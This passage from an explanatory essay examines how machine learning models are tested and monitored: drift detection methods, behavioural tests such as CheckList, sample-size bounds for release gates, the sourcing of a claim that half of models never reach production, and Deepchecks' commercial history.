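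Drift did little harm in one real case involving hospital data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, so they counted alarms in those periods as false. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing shares of other age groups, performance fell clearly and every detection method they tried raised an alarm.

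Their own method, D3M, looks for signs of harm without using labels. It generates many slightly different versions of the model's final layer that all fit the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the model's actual predictions. If this disagreement is unusually high on new cases, D3M gives an alarm. It rarely gave false alarms on the later hospital data, but it was unreliable with few cases. On heart disease records where the model was known to do worse, it detected the problem in 38 per cent of trials with 10 patients and 69 per cent with 50, and results varied widely between runs. A classifier trained to tell old data from new detected the problem in 98 per cent of trials with 50 patients. On a set of everyday photographs, however, the classifier succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials with 50 images, compared with 74 per cent for D3M.

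Oda tested both halves of the criticism on artificial data, where he knew what had changed. Each stream had 20,000 samples and changed halfway through, and he repeated each test ten times. A detector that used only the inputs found the input drift within 1,000 samples but missed every case of concept drift. Detectors that tracked the model's errors could find concept drift, but they also gave alarms when only the inputs had changed.

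Oda also measured what happened when a team retrained the model after every alarm. In one stream with concept drift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent. After input drift alone, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. A needless alarm can be expensive if people have to produce those labels by hand.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, look for such weaknesses before release. They fitted a causal model to survey data on mental health in the technology industry, changed the strength of particular relationships in the model, and used it to generate new data for testing a classifier. This exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not reveal. A team could use the method to find out how much a relationship would have to change before its classifier became unacceptable, though the answer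 depends on how well the causal model fits reality.

Defenders of drift alarms can accept these criticisms and still use the alarms as early warnings, as Leest and his co-authors argued in 2024 alongside their own criticism. The events that make a model wrong often also change its inputs, and engineers can see those changes while the labels are still missing. On this view, engineers can use an alarm to decide where to look, but they need measures of performance before deciding what to do.

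*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) turns this view into a rule. The system retrains the model only if it has detected drift, has enough labels and has measured a fall in performance past a set limit. If it detects drift but one of the other conditions is not met, it alerts a person. It also sends an alert if accuracy falls noticeably without any sign of drift. If the detector measured only inputs, the system would send an alert but not retrain the customer model when type A customers became more common. It would retrain the model for the rise in type C once enough labels had arrived. It would also send an alert about the fall to 71 per cent, but only after the company had the labels to measure it.

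*AEGIS*, a scheme for governing medical AI after release, also combines the two kinds of evidence. It gives its most serious drift warning only when more than 90 per cent of the input features have shifted. If the inputs look stable but the released model does worse on new data, *AEGIS* treats this as a possible sign of concept drift. *FMMO* (2026) is more cautious and sends an alert if any one of several methods detects a problem, so its users are less likely to miss a failure but should expect more false alarms.

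The 2026 study by Leest and colleagues presents a method for estimating a model's current performance, and the benefit of each repair, before new labels arrive. The method recreates the observed changes on older data with known labels. The researchers followed the music streaming model for twelve simulated weeks, with labels arriving 37 days late, and added five data faults. In week 6, a failure to combine tables affected a substantial share of users, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions. An error in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more. In wider tests on the same streaming data, the method's estimates of the F1 score had an average error of between 7 and 8.5 points out of 100, compared with about 11 points when assuming that nothing had changed.

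These tests favoured the method because the researchers created the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the team had identified them correctly. Even so, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving the service nearly doubled. The fall would have happened without the added faults, and the researchers could not establish its cause. A team that relied on these estimates would not have discovered the fall until the labels arrived.

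## How well does the comparison with software testing hold up?

Tannor's argument relies on the comparison with ordinary software, where testing before release makes sense. But a test proves less about a model than about a conventional program. Nobody can write down the right output for every input, engineers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model their tests cover, and a bad model can pass by luck.

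### Testing without a right answer

Software engineers call whatever supplies the correct answer in a test an "oracle". The interest function has one, but a loan model has none for a new applicant until the loan has ended. If a bank could write rules that gave the right answer for everyone, it would use them instead of a model. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a research review, lists finding good oracles and keeping them up to date among the difficulties of testing machine learning systems.

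The best reply is that a tester can know how an answer should change without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether a particular loan applicant will repay, but a higher income, with everything else the same, should not raise the model's estimate of the risk of default. A behavioural test changes an input and checks how the output responds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing such tests for language-processing models, and Jordan explains its three types of test. In an invariance test, the change should make no difference: praise for an instructor named Mark should still be classified as praise when the name is changed to Samantha. In a directional test, the output should move in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. A minimum functionality test is a set of cases, often simple or especially important ones, that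 the model has to get right.

Jordan gives the example of a model that predicts a higher price for a house when the tester reduces its floor area. The data did not include location, and small homes were more common in expensive cities, so the model had learned to associate small homes with high prices. The usual score would not reveal this, because the homes in the test data follow the same pattern. A search for duplicates or drift would not reveal it either, because the data are clean and the training and test sets match.

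Yan wrote tests of this kind for a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gave one woman in first class a survival probability of 1.0, and changing her surname made no difference. The probability fell to 0.85 with a much lower fare, to 0.56 when her sex was changed to male, and to 0 when her class was changed to third. Yan's test of the ticket number is less convincing because the code puts the new number in a field called "ticket", while the passenger's record uses "Ticket". The old number apparently stays in place, so the test would pass even if the model's predictions depended on the ticket number.

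The checks that Chorev and colleagues describe suit almost any project because they need little knowledge of the subject. A duplicate row, for example, looks much the same in loan records as in hospital records. A behavioural test, however, needs someone who knows which changes to the input should affect the model's output. Users of the Deepchecks library can add such a test as a custom check, but writing it takes up expert time, which Tannor hoped to save.

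That time may be well spent. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model found new bugs with CheckList, although it had already tested the model extensively. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### No counterpart to code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. If the tests run 80 of 100 lines, coverage is 80 per cent, and the programmer knows which 20 lines to look at next. Chorev conceded to VentureBeat in 2023 that machine learning has "no clear 'code coverage' alternatives".

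A model's behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned, not on which lines of code run, so a tester can run every line of the prediction code with one loan application and learn nothing about how the model will handle the next. Measuring coverage by inputs is also difficult. If a loan model uses ten features, and the bank divides each into five bands, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. A test set of 2,000 loans can include at most 0.02 per cent of them. Many of the rest will never occur, but no one knows in advance which ones will.

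Jordan mentioned a proposal to measure coverage inside the model by recording its internal values for each test example and calculating how much of the possible range the examples reach. He knew of no established convention for measuring coverage, and thought few people in the industry were asking about it.

Defenders of the analogy can answer that lacking a measure like code coverage is a small loss for models, because code can have full coverage and still be wrong. An interest function that returned 10 for every customer would pass a test whose correct answer was 10, with every line covered. Coverage does show what a test suite has left out, and a list of required behaviours can partly do the same for a model. CheckList uses a grid of language skills, such as handling negation, and types of test. An empty cell shows a gap in the tests, but the grid can't reveal a skill that nobody listed.

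Another substitute is to plant faults and count how many the tests catch. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, did this for a tool that checks neural network code before training. He inserted 17 classes of silent bug into working models. The tool caught 78 per cent of these bugs in 191 models from families new to it, compared with 40 per cent for an older set of checks. But of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that such a tool could detect.

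Gwardys did not measure Deepchecks, which tests data and trained models, but the same method would work. A tester would corrupt a sound dataset in known ways, run the suite and count the faults it reports. His results also suggest a reason to interpret a high count cautiously.

### When a pass is luck

An ordinary function normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, but a model's measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If a model's true accuracy is 85 per cent, it will pass a release gate that requires 90 correct predictions out of 100 about one time in ten. If a team submits ten such models, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent.

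*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a release system built around this problem. Users write a condition, such as requiring the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. They also set an error tolerance, ε, which is how far the estimate may be from the truth, and a failure probability, δ, which is how often the estimate may fall outside that tolerance. The system then calculates how many labelled samples the test needs.

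The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For n independent predictions, each either right or wrong, the chance that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

The 2 in front allows for estimates that are too high as well as too low. Setting this chance to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

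Estimating accuracy within 5 points at 99 per cent confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) requires about 1,060 samples (ln(200) / 0.005). Estimating it within 1 point at 99.9 per cent confidence requires about 38,000 (ln(2,000) / 0.0002). Most of the increase comes from the tighter tolerance, which alone would raise the number to about 26,500. For their basic estimate, Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version, which guards against error in only one direction and requires about 921 samples in the first case and 34,500 in the second.

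The same formula can be used in reverse to find the margin of error for a test set of a given size. With the bank's 2,000 test loans, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of about 3.6 points either way at 99 per cent confidence. For the 100 self-employed applicants, the margin is about 16 points. The model's measured accuracy for them is 40 per cent, so far below the 93 per cent for everyone else that the gap is almost certainly real, but a gap of ten points in a group that small could easily be chance.

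These figures are cautious because the inequality has to hold whatever the model's accuracy. For a model that is right about 90 per cent of the time, a common approximation gives roughly 240 samples for the first case instead of 1,060. Both calculations assume that the samples come from the population the model will serve. If next year's applicants are different, 38,000 of last year's loans will give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on last year's applicants, which may differ from its accuracy on the new ones. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect such a change.

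Test data also wear out. A programmer can run a software test thousands of times without weakening it, but a developer who learns whether each model passed can adjust the next one to suit the test set. After 32 tests there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of passes and fails, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Renggli and colleagues therefore divide δ by 2³² if developers see each result, but only by 32 if they see none. Their basic method needs these numbers of labelled samples for 32 tests at 99.9 per cent reliability:

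| Condition | Tolerance | Developers see no results | Developers see every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model reaches a minimum accuracy | 5 points | 2,075 | 5,818 |
| New model reaches a minimum accuracy | 1 point | 51,868 | 145,443 |
| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 5 points | 8,854 | 23,826 |
| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 1 point | 221,333 | 595,633 |

In *Continuous integration of machine learning models with ease.ml/ci*, Colyer says test sets have a "shelf-life". He also wonders how developers who never see the results would know that a model needs more work. As a compromise, the system can report every result but require new test data as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developer has learned only that every attempt failed, so the smaller sample is enough.

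Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. That works for sorting photographs, but a bank can't get its labels faster by hiring people, because it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

The researchers' best way to reduce the labelling is to label only the cases on which the old and new models disagree, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on at most 10 per cent of cases, 2,188 labels per new model are enough for a tolerance of one point at 99.99 per cent reliability. The researchers also tried the system on eight successive models from a contest to classify emotions in text. For a tolerance of two points, the basic method would have needed 44,268 samples, but the improved one needed about 5,500. The system kept the seventh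 model and rejected the eighth, which had looked better on the developer's own data but did worse on the contest's.

Pass/fail checks like those used in software testing can work for models, but a pass has to be reported with a sample size and a margin of error. A rule that fails a model when its test score is 10 per cent below its training score gives the same result for 100 samples as for 100,000, although the result from 100 samples is far less reliable.

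### Do half of all models fail to reach production?

An imperfect comparison can still lead to good advice if testing makes models fail less. Deepchecks opened its 2023 press release with a problem for testing to solve, stating that only half of machine learning models reach production and that those that do often run late, go over budget or fail "in spectacular ways". It gave no source. VentureBeat attributed the claim to Chorev, and Jewish Business News (2023) printed nearly the same words as a quotation from Tannor. The release itself presents them as the company's words and quotes Tannor instead on deploying software without testing it first.

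The closest support comes from two surveys by the research firm Gartner. The first, of 699 people in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, found that on average 54 per cent of AI projects went from pilot to production (Gartner, 2022). The second found 48 per cent (Gartner, 2024). Both figures are for projects rather than models, and one project may train dozens of models and release one. VentureBeat wrote "models" instead of "projects" when it reported the 2022 survey, which may be the source of the claim's wording.

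"About half of AI projects" is therefore a fair summary of the surveys, but the surveys don't support the suggestion that better testing would raise the figure. In 2022 Gartner blamed the difficulty of connecting algorithms to business value. In 2024, 49 per cent of respondents named estimating and demonstrating that value as an obstacle to adopting AI, more than named any other. Some pilots also end because they show that an idea is not worth pursuing. Gartner's announcements contain no figures on spectacular failures.

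Gartner (2025) found that 45 per cent of leaders in organisations with high AI maturity kept their AI projects running for at least three years, compared with 20 per cent in organisations with low maturity. Mature organisations probably test more, but they also choose projects differently and have stronger governance, so the survey can't isolate the effect of testing.

### What happens when organisations test more

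*DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool built on Deepchecks. The tool runs up to 44 checks on tables, 19 on text or 17 on images. It sends the results to a server, where language-model agents examine the dataset's statistics, the Deepchecks report and the saved model. Another agent combines their findings into a list of likely causes, ranked by severity, with suggested repairs.

Their evidence is interviews, demonstrations and one consulting project, in which an unnamed company wanted to measure food waste from photographs. Deepchecks reported a label drift score of 0.92 against a limit of 0.15, and three-quarters of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. Brightness and colour also differed sharply between the two sets. DeepFix advised the team to stop development, split the data again and standardise how it took the photographs. The checks found an important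 problem, because an accuracy score from that split would have meant almost nothing.

Seydou and Sharma don't report how many faults the tool missed or how many false alarms it raised, and they report no comparison with a team that worked without it. They plan to compare the tool with other methods, remove parts of the AI analysis one at a time and run a study with 30 users. As described, even these experiments would mostly measure what the agents add to the checks, not how useful the checks are. They also say that a Deepchecks report is hard to understand without a background in data science. If so, a ready-made suite saves experts from writing tests, but experts must still interpret the results.

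*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes how the travel company Booking.com assessed hundreds of machine learning systems with its own software. Each system gets no gap points for a requirement it meets, 1 for a small gap and 2 for a large one. Its score is the percentage of possible gap points it avoids, so a system with 15 out of 50 scores 70. The requirements include validating input data, beating a simple baseline, monitoring for drift and, for the full standard, running tests that cover 80 per cent of the code. The company expects more of systems that matter more to the business. Some staff called requirements such as test coverage arbitrary and too strict.

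Compliance improved on almost every requirement after the company introduced the framework, though monitoring remained a major gap. The score measures compliance, so a higher score does not show that predictions improved. Individual cases are more informative. In one, a data source failed and a model that suggested departure airports began suggesting the most popular airport to everyone. A review found gaps in testing, monitoring and ownership, and Castelli and colleagues believe closing them could have exposed the fault sooner.

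They also ran live experiments on systems that had no retraining schedule, giving some users predictions from the existing system and others predictions from a simple baseline. In most cases the baseline did no worse, although the systems had beaten simple baselines when they were new. This is good evidence for testing models after release, as Tannor recommends, but it favours experiments on real users over test suites that run on stored data. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) consistently said that nothing replaces validation in production, although some tested models before release on data that shifted week by week.

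No published study appears to compare how often models fail in use with and without the kind of systematic testing Tannor proposes. The CheckList experiment comes closest because it had a comparison group, but it counted the bugs people found, not the failures users experienced. The case for such testing rests on examples of real faults it has caught and on the reasonable assumption that catching faults early prevents some harm.

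### Popularity and commercial interest

Adoption figures can't fill that gap. Tannor reported about 900 GitHub stars (public bookmarks on the code-sharing site) within two weeks of the library's release. A week or so later it had only just passed 3,000 downloads, and he thought many people had starred and shared it before trying it. He also warned that downloads are hard to interpret, since one may serve an organisation with thousands of users. Downloads can also overstate use, because an automated test server may download the package again for every run.

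By June 2023 the company claimed more than 500,000 downloads and named Amazon Web Services, Booking.com and Wix as users. A later announcement, CDO Magazine's *Deepchecks Announces Groundbreaking LLM Evaluation Solution for Advanced AI System Validation*, put the number at 900,000. These figures suggest that many people wanted to try such a library, but they don't show how many kept using it or whether their models improved.

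The analyst Andy Thurai told SiliconANGLE in June 2023 that Deepchecks' market was very crowded and that tools for testing, validation and monitoring were already widely available. In April 2023, Thoughtworks, which had no stake in Deepchecks, advised readers to assess the tool for their particular needs and noted that no single tool could handle all the tests a machine learning project requires.

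Tannor was open about his commercial interest, writing in 2022 that he expected members of the library's community to prefer Deepchecks when their employers came to buy. This interest is a reason to give the company's unsourced claims less weight than the faults outsiders found with its checks.

In 2023 the company extended its business to applications built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Tannor said companies were building rough prototypes extremely quickly but taking far longer than they expected to get versions ready for production, largely because of problems with quality, consistency and following policies. He was again describing what his company saw in the market. Gartner's 2024 survey found that AI projects of all kinds took an average of eight months to go from prototype to production, which fits his account of the delay but doesn't test his explanation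 for it.

The comparison with software testing is weaker for language models, because they can give many acceptable answers to the same question. CDO Magazine describes a product that checks whether answers are accurate, relevant and safe, partly by using a "golden set" of examples that people have selected. A team still has to decide what makes open-ended text a good answer.

This newer work led to the May 2026 agreement with Check Point, which wanted help building AI agents that manage network security. Ofir Korzenyak, its vice-president for AI technologies, said that any system of several agents needs a strong evaluation layer to measure and improve it over time. The companies did not disclose the price. According to CTech's *Check Point acquires Israeli AI startup Deepchecks' team and technology* (2026), industry sources estimated it at 10 to 20 million dollars, for a company that had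 raised 14 million.
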